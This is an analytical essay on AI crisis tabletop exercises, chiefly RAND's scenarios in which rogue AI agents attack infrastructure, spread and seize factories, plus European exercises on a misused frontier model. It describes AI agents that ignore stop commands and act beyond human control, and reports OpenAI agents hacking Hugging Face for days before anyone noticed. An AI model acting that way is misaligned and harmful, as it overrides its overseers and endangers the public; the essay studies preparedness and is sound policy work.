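# What AI Crisis Exercises Show About Decisions That Must Be Made Within Hours

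## What a crisis exercise is and what it can show

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. The people who would handle the emergency, or stand-ins for them, are given an invented crisis and work out what they would do. Governments, armed forces, operators of critical infrastructure and private companies hold these exercises, and the Pentagon has held them for decades.

AI emergencies are a newer subject for crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario about rogue AI agents that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. AI companies also rehearse for crises. Axios reporter Maria Curi, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026), quotes an OpenAI spokesperson confirming that the company's teams talk through possible crises.

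Crisis exercises are appealing partly because there is little else to study. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend that political scientists use games to study rare events, for which direct evidence is scarce. Large AI emergencies are extremely rare. How much people can learn from rehearsing one depends on the kind of exercise and how often the organisers repeat it.

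### From a conversation to a deployment

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. No one carries out their decisions, so if they order a data centre taken offline, a notetaker records the order and the servers keep running.

In a wargame the players' choices change what happens next, usually because there are opposing sides. If players order the data centre offline, an opponent or referee responds, or a set of rules determines the result. The line between wargames and tabletops is loose. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) defines a wargame as having human players, a scenario and rules, a definition many tabletops would also meet. The US government's manual for emergency planners, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), allows for games whose consequences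 the organisers wrote in advance.

Planners distinguish drills from full-scale exercises, though people often speak of a "full-scale drill". A drill tests a single procedure, such as the response to one phishing email. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations send real people and equipment to a site and act as if the event had happened, according to *Exercise Descriptions* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. A functional exercise falls between the two, with command staff working in real time but not sending out crews or equipment.

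Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026), in *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, give typical figures:

| Type | What people do | Length | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario in role | 2–8 hours | 4–8 weeks |
| Game | Compete in a simulated incident | 2–8 hours | 8–16 weeks |
| Drill | Carry out one part of a playbook | 1–2 hours | 16–32 weeks |
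| Operational exercise | Respond across a whole organisation | 1–2 days or more | 32 weeks or more |

Elsewhere in the same guide they are more cautious, and advise starting at least six months ahead for any exercise. Their formula starts with six months and adds the length in days, multiplied by scores for complexity and the number of outside groups, and divided by a score for the planners' experience. A two-day national exercise that scores the maximum of 5 for both complexity and outside groups, with planners who score a middling 3 for experience, needs 6 + (2 × 5 × 5) / 3, or about 23 months. That lead time is awkward for AI, which changes so fast that RAND sets its scenarios only 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND also kept its sessions to two hours, with no homework for the players, so that it could repeat them with many different groups.

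### One session

Suppose a two-hour tabletop exercise has two turns. A turn is one round of play that covers a stated period of scenario time. The session opens with the rules, and each player learns which office they hold, what that office may decide and whom they can contact. An expert then briefs everyone on the situation and takes questions.

The organisers then move the story forward with injects, which are pieces of new information such as an alert, a news report or a call from a foreign ministry. In larger exercises they work from a master list that gives each inject a scenario time, a sender, a recipient and an expected response. Planners who follow HSEEP may also keep contingency injects in reserve in case the players don't respond as expected. The facilitator leads a discussion of aims and options and pushes for a recommendation, while notetakers record what people say.

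The second turn starts later in the scenario, usually after the situation has worsened, and the group goes through briefing, discussion and recommendation again. In a closing review, which planners call a hotwash, the players go back over their decisions and say what they would change. The organisers later write an after-action report, which describes what players did and what should change, and often lists corrections and who is responsible for each.

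When an exercise runs late, the closing debrief loses time. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues ran 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates, and report in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) that trainees consistently wanted a longer debrief than the schedule gave them. The researchers think most of the learning happens in the debrief, when teams compare their decisions and hear why the designers built the scenario as they did.

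### Three clocks

Studying decisions that must be made within hours requires distinguishing between the time players have in the room, the time that passes in the scenario, and the time a real crisis would allow.

A two-hour session with two turns and twelve players gives each player little time to speak. If the expert's briefing takes 15 minutes per turn, 45 minutes of each turn remain, or 3 minutes and 45 seconds per player. That leaves no time for the facilitator, questions or the closing review. If the review takes ten minutes and the facilitator does a quarter of the talking, each player has two and a half minutes per turn. That is enough for someone playing a defence secretary to state a position and perhaps answer one objection, but too little for anyone to work through a plan for shutting down part of the power grid. Players also won't get equal time. Vykopal and colleagues settled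 on three as the best team size because some people took less part in larger teams.

In a discussion-based exercise, scenario time runs much faster than real time. A week can pass between slides, and injects let a group cover an incident of several weeks in an afternoon. But nobody makes decisions during the skipped time, so problems that would have arisen then, such as an unreturned call or a lawyer who wanted another day, come up only if the organisers wrote them in. Drills and full-scale exercises don't have this gap because people respond in real time.

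The third clock is the time events allow before the damage is done or an option closes, and AI may be shortening it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks.

If a group in a tabletop exercise reaches a recommendation after 45 minutes of talk, a government might not be able to do so as quickly. The players are already in one room, an expert has told them what is known, and they have no other work to do. Officials with six hours to decide would spend some of that time finding each other, but they would also have staff working in parallel and more than four minutes each to speak. A tabletop can therefore make a decision look faster or slower than it would really be. To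 measure delay, organisers need an exercise that runs in real time.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence an exercise yields is a list of what players say they want. RAND's notetakers write down the capabilities and playbooks that players call for, along with some that the discussion only implies. These lists are useful leads, but players don't have to find the money for what they request, and nothing in the session tests whether it would have helped.

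Players' choices are better evidence, particularly when taking one option rules out another. In a discussion, though, the recorded choice may be a notetaker's interpretation of the conversation. Software can reduce this problem. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues use logs every email, every use of a tool and the time each team took to reach set points in the scenario. Even with good records, one session is only one observation. A game played once shows "a" possible future, as an article in Lawfare puts it, and there is no way to tell whether it is the most likely one.

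Repeating an exercise helps, because if the same thing happens with four different groups, one forceful person is unlikely to be the cause. In RAND's four runs, every group argued over who was behind the attack, while only two discussed how the public would react. A pattern across runs is most informative when the scenario did not prompt it, and here the organisers prompted the argument about the attacker by withholding the attacker's identity in the opening turn and inviting players to consider it.

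Random assignment is the strongest of the four. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisers can write one scenario, vary a single condition, randomly assign players to the versions and compare what they do. Because everything else stays the same, the organisers can attribute a difference in behaviour to that condition once they have ruled out chance. Most wargames fall far short of this because organisers rarely repeat one with exactly the same scenario and starting position.

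Ruling out luck takes more sessions than it might seem. Suppose an organiser runs four sessions and tells two of the groups, picked at random, that the attacker is a rogue AI. Both of those groups order a shutdown and the other two do not. If the information made no difference and two of the four groups were going to order a shutdown anyway, there would still be a one in six chance that those two were the ones informed. With eight sessions split four and four, the chance of an equally clean result would be one in 70. The number of sessions matters here, rather than the number of players, because people in the same room influence each other. Eight sessions of twelve players would require 96 senior officials.

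This is why experimenters tend to simplify. SIGNAL, the game that Letchford and colleagues built, has three invented countries named after colours, and thousands of people have played it. They acknowledge that it lacks the realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar offers. A randomised result is firm evidence of how people behave in the game, but not necessarily of how a national security adviser would behave.

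### Who plays, who writes, who reports

The result of an exercise depends partly on whom the organisers invite. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part in RAND's four runs, 33 of them analysts from RAND or other research organisations. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none was a current or former senior principal. RAND also invited policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI, and they may well take an AI threat more seriously than the cabinet that would face it.

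The organisers also write the scenario and often the list of possible responses. They can steer the game during play by adding an event to the scenario (a contingency inject) or through a white cell, a group of non-players who decide what each move leads to. Letchford and colleagues say the white cell is a source of bias and makes a game harder to repeat exactly. RAND made small changes to its scenario and response options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible if the aim is a better discussion, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

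Players in a crisis exercise face no real consequences for their mistakes. Under HSEEP, facilitators should remind tabletop players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which is good for candour and probably for learning. But a player can also close the ports or accuse a nuclear power without having to answer to anyone afterwards. This might make people bolder than they would be in office, or it might equally make them less willing to gamble, since they face no real disaster. An exercise cannot show which is true without a comparable real crisis.

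The last step is the write-up. RAND's own analysts watched the sessions, went through the notes and judged which issues had mattered most, and their colleagues reviewed the text. This is normal practice and no sign of bad faith. Smith and colleagues also disclose the guest list and the changes between runs, which made the criticisms above possible. But an organisation that runs exercises about a danger has some interest in finding that the danger needs attention, and outsiders can rarely check the raw notes.

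### Does rehearsing a catastrophe make it look likely?

Sean Lawson, who writes the newsletter AI with Footnotes, objects mainly to how people use crisis exercises afterwards, and less to what happens during them. On 9 October 2026, Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. Lawson (2026) replied five days later in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity policy had followed this script for thirty years. In the script, catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. He argues that journalists reinforce the script by "treating the scenario itself as evidence of threat".

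Lawson can point to a 1996 RAND study from its "Day After" series of games, which imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. RAND later modelled its AI exercises on the format of that series. Thirty years after the study, the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson ranks cyberattacks as the least effective of Iran's responses so far. According to the paper *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, some advocates of cybersecurity turned to stories of collapsing infrastructure because they thought fear would persuade people after sober argument had failed. Lawson suspects a similar motive now, with Congress as the audience. Curi's reporting gives this suspicion some support, since it found that the companies' planning centres on educating members of Congress and that executives hope to shape the laws that would follow a first disaster.

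The usual reply is that an exercise tests the response to an event and does not estimate its probability. A hospital fire drill, for example, shows whether staff can move the patients, but not how likely a fire is. OpenAI's spokesperson made this point to Curi, saying that the company's scenarios are "not treated as inevitable". RAND's team likewise emphasized loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it, because the potential harm is so large. They conceded that it is unclear how this would happen. Lawson also agrees that contingency planning is worth doing.

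The reply works as a defence of rehearsing, but Lawson is right about journalists and legislators who take the rehearsal as a forecast. However, the thirty-year record is weaker support than it looks, because for nearly all of that time no AI system could carry out an attack by itself, and one now has. According to Axios, Reuters' sources said OpenAI did not notice its agent's days of hacking until after someone had notified the FBI. The hacking was far less serious than a blackout, but it provides evidence about the threat that a scenario cannot.

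Organisers still need some view of which crises are likely, drawn from incident records and technical tests. An agency with time for two exercises a year needs that view to choose which two crises to rehearse. The agency also needs it to decide what to do with the findings, because a contact list that works at night or a backup communications line will help in many kinds of emergency, while a playbook for taking factories back from rogue AI agents will help only if something close to that scenario happens.

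## RAND's simulated White House meetings on AI emergencies

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, rogue AI agents take over factories. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, as part of its Infinite Potential series, also called the "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition.

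RAND began the series because it doubted that the US government could deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. AGI's effects could be very large but are hard to foresee, so Smith and colleagues expect US policy to develop in response to crises. Officials can still prepare for those crises, so in each session the researchers look for the questions players try to settle before deciding, and the capabilities and playbooks they wish they had.

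### The players

In Robot Insurgency, players act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries and agency heads meet without the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who convenes the meeting. Players discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a course of action to the president. RAND asks only for light role-play. Someone playing the treasury secretary should speak for the Treasury's interests, but may depart from them and need not imitate any real secretary.

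The mix of players varied a great deal from run to run:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Run 4 came closest to a real meeting because everyone in it was a current or former official. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials across the four runs included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations.

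Smith and colleagues don't report the runs separately, so readers can't compare the officials in run 4 with the mostly junior group in run 3. They do say which issues came up in all four runs. If experienced officials and junior analysts struggle with the same issue, inexperience is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### Why the attacker's identity mattered so much

The first turn opens with a cyberattack on cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines that act in the physical world), which has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, there is disruption across the country, and US intelligence reports similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The government is considering shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

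All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the U.S. response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively to stop China from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

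A government can't easily mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on network defence, and a wrong choice would be hard to undo. If the culprit turned out to be a rogue AI agent, mobilising would have antagonised the partner the United States most needed while the agent kept spreading. If China was behind the attack, asking for its help would have given it time and perhaps a look at American defences.

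This uncertainty could stall a meeting, but Smith and colleagues don't tally the groups' final recommendations, so it is unclear how often it prevented a decision.

To choose a diplomatic response, players needed less than full attribution (establishing who or what caused the attack). An attack by either terrorists or a rogue AI would call for working with China, so players most urgently needed to know whether China was responsible. An investigator who could rule out China within a day would have been very useful, even without knowing who was behind the attack.

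AI agents make it harder to determine who is responsible for an attack, because an agent's owner may not have ordered it. Players asked for ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and for ways to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory by mistake would be Chinese in origin, but treating its actions as an act of war might be a disaster.

Better evidence would not always end the argument either. Two advisers could agree that there is a 50 percent chance that China is responsible and still disagree about whether to confront it. One thinks that trusting a guilty China would be twice as bad as confronting an innocent one, so she favours confrontation whenever the chance of guilt is above one in three. The other thinks that confronting an innocent China would be twice as bad as trusting a guilty one, so he wants the chance to be above two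 in three. They would still disagree if investigators raised the figure to 60 percent. They would agree only if the evidence moved it below one in three or above two in three.

Waiting for evidence is also risky. Every group worried about further attacks, and players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if the prevention was itself disruptive. They therefore had a reason to act quickly, even though not knowing who the attacker was gave them a reason to wait.

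### Steps that don't depend on the answer

Players got around part of the problem by looking for no-regret actions, meaning steps worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis turns out to be. Smith and colleagues list these:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and around military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers may have compromised
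- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

These actions make sense whoever the attacker is, but they have drawbacks, so calling them "no-regret" is a slight overstatement. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, which could include a hospital. Changing stolen passwords takes minutes, but strengthening some other defences takes months of engineering. The last item on the list is only a plan, which somebody would have to write during the emergency and then carry out.

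Much of this work would be easier before a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a workshop where policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined experts from RAND and other institutions to look for "no regrets" preparations. They considered AI misuse, proliferation and possible loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that the risks could be serious, though they were unsure about timelines and the term "AGI" is contested. A preparation passes this version of the test if it is worth having no matter when very capable AI arrives. Backup controls for a water system probably pass both versions, since they would help whether the threat was a foreign state, a criminal gang or a rogue agent, and whether it came this year or in ten years.

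### Shutting down the right machines

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to isolate critical infrastructure from attack, but they doubted that the United States could do it. Shutting down everything would itself do enormous damage, so players asked for targeted shutdowns of the riskiest systems. The country's uncertain ability to shut down and isolate systems was the second big obstacle, and unlike the first, it would remain even if everyone knew who the attacker was.

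Before the government orders the delivery robots in one city to stop, someone has to know which models are vulnerable, which companies operate them, and what else will fail when the robots stop. The government then has to reach those companies, some of which may be abroad because many of the robots are imported. The companies need a way to send a stop command, and an infected robot may ignore it.

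Players had trouble with nearly all of these steps. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how best to take them offline. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list is a reasonable guide to where failures would do the most harm, but it names whole sectors, such as energy and health care, which are too broad to take offline.

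Players also didn't know how the government would coordinate a shutdown with private companies at short notice. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the software failed, and players were also interested in manual backups. They wanted estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures before ordering them.

Two groups spent time on backcasting, which means working backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it or made it milder. Both raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed shutdown switches. The security concern is that an attacker could steal a system that lets the government stop every robot in a city.

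Who took part probably made this obstacle look worse. RAND's participant table lists only officials and analysts, and nobody from a company that makes or operates these machines. A robot manufacturer might have told the group that it could stop its whole fleet in seconds, or that it had no way to do so. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier set of "Day After" exercises that included people from telecommunications and information systems companies alongside senior national security figures. The Robot Insurgency runs are good evidence that officials and analysts don't know how a targeted shutdown would work, but weaker evidence that nobody does.

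Companies could fill some of the gap. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and published research to identify what businesses and civil society groups can do about AI risks. They suggest that AI developers, cloud providers and organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes set up formal routes for escalating a problem. For smaller users of AI, they propose a shorter list, including a named executive in charge, an inventory of the organisation's AI uses, and procedures for a human to override the AI where the consequences are serious.

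A hospital that had done this could tell the government which AI systems it runs and who can switch them off. The government would still have to gather such answers from thousands of organisations, possibly over a damaged network. And an inventory of AI uses would miss a pump or lift without AI that an outside agent has broken into.

### A week later

The second turn takes place a week after the first. Players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through cyber-physical systems around the world, and have begun to take control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

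The news led players in all four runs to say that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They doubted that diplomats could arrange it in time, so they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand for this kind of emergency. Both governments could then get used to discussing the threat before they had to act on it.

Such a channel might have been even more useful in the first turn, when American officials could have asked whether Chinese robots and power stations were also under attack. A denial of responsibility would mean little, because a guilty government would also deny it. Technical evidence of the same attack inside China would be more convincing, but Beijing would have to reveal weaknesses in its own systems, and Washington would have to believe the evidence was genuine.

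Players didn't fully trust China even as a partner. They worried that China or other states might take advantage while the United States was busy, and asked for flexible ways to deter them. A government would have to do this carefully, because sending ships to deter an attack could look like preparing to launch one.

The second turn also comes closest to testing how much attribution helps. Players now had the attribution they had wanted a week earlier, but they still didn't know how to stop the agents. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy and would hit other people's servers along with the AI's. Many players thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

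The comparison is imperfect because the situation had also got much worse between the turns. Attribution on the first day might have been far more useful than on the eighth. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that faster attribution would achieve much unless somebody also worked out how to shut things down.

Players also wanted to understand the agents' motives and to capture copies of the AI model for study, through either a government team or a rapid partnership with AI companies. In every run, some players argued that defenders would need their own AI and wanted a plan to keep developing it during an attack. Every group wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Players also suggested rules of engagement for autonomous opponents, since in the scenario the United States had never faced one.

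All four groups recommended responses that would need large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Smith and colleagues record only one group pointing out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the usual ways of reaching them might not work. Players can easily overlook this problem in a conference room, but they would have to confront it in a full-scale exercise that required them to make the calls.

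### What to tell the public

Two groups discussed how the public would react. In the first turn they wanted to prevent panic, and in the second they considered what people might do to protect themselves. Public panic is one of the standard assumptions in cyberattack scenarios that Lawson objects to.

The players disagreed about whether citizens should help fight the threat, and neither group resolved the disagreement. Some thought the threat was serious enough for something like civil defence, in which citizens might destroy robots and other machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would destroy machines needed to end the crisis and might make the damage worse. Both groups agreed only that the government would need effective messages, whatever it asked of people.

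Asking citizens to smash dangerous machines is a crude way to shut them down without a list, a switch or an arrangement with the manufacturers. But citizens would know even less than the principals about which machines were infected. Someone who smashes a delivery robot might destroy a neighbour's only means of getting medicine. A message naming particular models would prevent some of these mistakes, but the government could write it only if it had the list that players said was missing.

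Officials who agree that "effective messaging" is necessary still have to decide whether people should stay away from machines, disconnect them or destroy them, and a communications plan can't replace that decision. Only half the groups chose to discuss the public at all, so the exercises provide little evidence of what most officials would prefer.

### Do the same problems appear in other scenarios?

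Robot Insurgency is a small part of a series in which the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved. He counts more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of "hundreds" of simulations. RAND Europe has also used the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

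In the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Players again depended on a technical judgement they couldn't make themselves, this time about whether the claims behind China's timetable and the company's announcement were true. They wanted the government to have its own understanding of advanced AI and a framework for dealing with the companies that build it.

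Players split over China again in Two Moonshots. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about AI safety were prepared to give up some advantage in return for an entente with Beijing. Much of the dispute depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. An investigation might settle such a dispute after a cyberattack, but it could not have settled this one, because the players were making predictions about a technology they didn't define the same way.

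How players defined AGI even affected how much time they thought they had. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, the deadline might be obvious, as when a power grid is failing. But officials might also convince themselves of a deadline that doesn't exist, and a faster process would then only lead them to make a mistake sooner.

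Viral Uplift is closer to an ordinary emergency. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, and does not highlight who caused the outbreak as a main issue. This suggests that the argument over attribution in Robot Insurgency arose largely because that scenario hides the attacker, and that not every AI emergency will produce one.

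Players in Viral Uplift struggled to choose between restricting AI models and focusing on the people who might misuse them. As with the shutdown problem, the government can only restrict what somebody still controls. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, from people who already have a copy. Players also debated how much AI changes biological threats, when the United States should escalate, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

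*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report in the series and the closest to a synthesis. It draws together 26 runs of the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario, held from April 2025 to May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every run, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The report's first takeaway is that this could overwhelm existing safety nets.

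That is good evidence that the worry is common among the kinds of people RAND invites. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly employers would replace workers, because the organisers decided that when they wrote the scenarios. The combined report leaves out Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, so it isn't the comparison across the whole series that Girven promised in 2025. Unemployment would normally give a government weeks or months to respond, so these 26 runs are less informative about decisions that must be made within hours.

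Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Outside the series, RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) examines how governments should make decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks. It recommends more AI expertise in government, more resilient infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyberdefence, which is much the same as what players in Robot Insurgency asked for. It also recommends more wargames, as organisations that run them tend to do.

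Demand for technical expertise seems to recur across the exercises. Players facing a cyberattack wanted people who could analyse the AI responsible, and players facing a company's claim to have built AGI wanted people who could check the claim. In both cases, private companies had much of the expertise, so players also wanted to establish working relationships with them before a crisis. The recurring need for experts is probably the most useful finding in the series for a government with a limited budget, because the same small team could help in several crises.

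Many of the other requests follow from the scenario. Players who faced a virus gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, while players who faced infected robots asked for ways to switch off robots. There's nothing wrong with that, but it gives the scenario writers a large influence over what players request. If RAND ran a scenario about AI agents manipulating financial markets, players would presumably ask for better ways to halt trading.

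The reports aren't independent of each other. Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the economic scenarios, the teams overlap in other ways, and the exercises share a format. Analysts who look for gaps in the government's preparations will also generally find some, and a group that thought existing arrangements were adequate would struggle to influence this kind of report.

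The four reports cover 46 of the hundreds of runs in the series. A finding from all the runs, with counts of how many groups made each choice, would be far more informative than another list of requests. RAND says it intends to look for trends across more runs, and it may already have the notes to do so.

### Would the things players asked for have helped?

The four Robot Insurgency runs can't show whether the capabilities that players asked for would have helped, because no group faced the attack with any of them. Every group began without rapid attribution, a targeted shutdown system or a detailed response plan.

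RAND also had no comparison group that faced the same attack from human hackers. Those players might well have asked for resilient infrastructure, secure communications and a shutdown plan too. Without that comparison, it's hard to say which problems come from AI and which are common to any large cyberattack. The answer affects who should fix them, since an agency that already handles cyberattacks could work on the common problems without waiting for a new AI policy.

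Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. They propose giving future players a way to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, or changing the scenario to reflect investment in protecting infrastructure. They also suggest asking players to criticise a ready-made playbook. If the organisers made each of these changes for randomly chosen groups, they could see whether those groups decided sooner or gave more specific orders than the others.

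Even then, a tabletop exercise would measure only part of what matters. The two advisers disagree about China when it is 50 percent likely to be guilty, but a new attribution team that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not China is guilty, would settle their argument within minutes. If the team blames China, the chance of guilt rises to 80 percent and both advisers favour confrontation. If the team clears China, the chance falls to 20 percent and both favour cooperation.

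This would look like a great success in an exercise, even though the attribution team is wrong one time in five and the advisers would then agree quickly on the wrong policy. To measure the harm, the organisers would need to decide on the true culprit in advance, let the attribution team make mistakes, and play out the consequences as in a wargame.

A shutdown capability has the same difficulty. Players with a list of vulnerable robots and a number to call might give a clear order within ten minutes, but the exercise wouldn't show whether the robots would stop. Engineers could test that separately on a few real machines.

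A response plan would take fewer resources to test than either of these. RAND could write one for Robot Insurgency, give it to half of the groups, and check whether they noticed things the others missed, such as the state of the telephone network. Only one of the first four groups is on record as noticing that, so a good plan could help considerably.

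## European officials and a national AI model misused for cyberattacks

Most of the players in the Robot Insurgency runs were analysts. RAND Europe has since run three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which senior officials played all the cabinet members. Each exercise had 15 to 20 officials. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

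The exercises use the two-turn "Day After" format. They involve FlowGPT, an invented frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT at scale for cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

The European players had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis at all, a question that comes before identifying the attackers. The attackers' identity preoccupied the American players, but Shamir and colleagues do not list it among the main issues here.

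### Is this a crisis yet?

Cyberattacks happen all the time, so the FlowGPT players had to decide when the pace and scale of AI-enabled attacks turn a routine problem into a national crisis. Robot Insurgency opens with 26 people dead, which makes the seriousness of the situation clear from the start. The FlowGPT players had no escalation threshold, a condition agreed in advance for referring an incident to a higher authority, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

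Suppose a country's cyber agency normally handles 40 serious attacks a week and is now handling 90. The head of the agency wants more staff, the interior minister wants emergency powers, and the economics minister points out that no single attack has been worse than last year's. None of them is obviously wrong. If they had agreed a year earlier that the cabinet would meet when attacks reached 80 a week, they could have gone straight to deciding how to respond. The threshold of 80 is arbitrary, but agreeing on one in advance can end this argument when careful discussion may not.

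Some thresholds would not have helped much. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that rules triggered by single incidents can miss harms that emerge only from a pattern. Its examples are large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, but such rules would also miss the pattern if criminals used FlowGPT to rob hundreds of small firms. The post also warns against tying thresholds closely to legal definitions. An official with a few hours to decide can't easily test whether an incident is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

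Escalating whenever attackers use AI would not help either. In a white paper on AI and cyberattacks, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that policymakers can now assume for most purposes that attackers use it. The more important questions are how much capability AI adds and what the attacks do.

The debate over definitions was a problem partly because the players had little time. If the sessions lasted two hours, like RAND's American ones, each of twenty players had about 90 seconds to speak per turn. One round of opinions on whether the situation was a crisis would have used up the turn. A real cabinet would have more time, and some of the debate would be useful, since working out what is happening is part of responding to it.

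The exercises also can't show how much time a threshold would have saved, because there was no comparison group with one. Players with a threshold might have argued about whether the attacks met it. A cabinet can also act before deciding whether the problem is routine. Telling hospitals to install security updates is a no-regret action, because it does little harm if ministers later decide that the problem was routine.

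### Acting against a company the state has backed

To restrict FlowGPT, ministers would have to admit that their own oversight had failed. They would also face the political and economic consequences of acting against a company they had promoted as a strategic asset.

This conflict of interest makes the missing threshold more serious. A cabinet that has to decide during the attacks has a reason to call them routine, because declaring a crisis would draw attention to a product it paid for. Ministers would find it harder to relax a threshold they had agreed on before anyone knew which company it would embarrass.

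The players probably felt less of this pressure than real ministers would. They had not announced the funding or posed for photographs with the founder, and they would not have to explain themselves to parliament the next morning. A real government would probably be slower to act against its national champion.

Governments can move quickly against a leading domestic AI company when they want to. On 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before RAND Europe published its findings, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access for non-Americans to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days earlier. According to the German broadcaster DW, the administration cited the security risk from jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safety rules. It lifted the ban after several weeks, the think tank CEPA reports. But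 this is a poor test of how a government treats a company it has promoted, because Anthropic was hardly a favourite of the administration. DW described the order as Trump's "latest crackdown" on the company.

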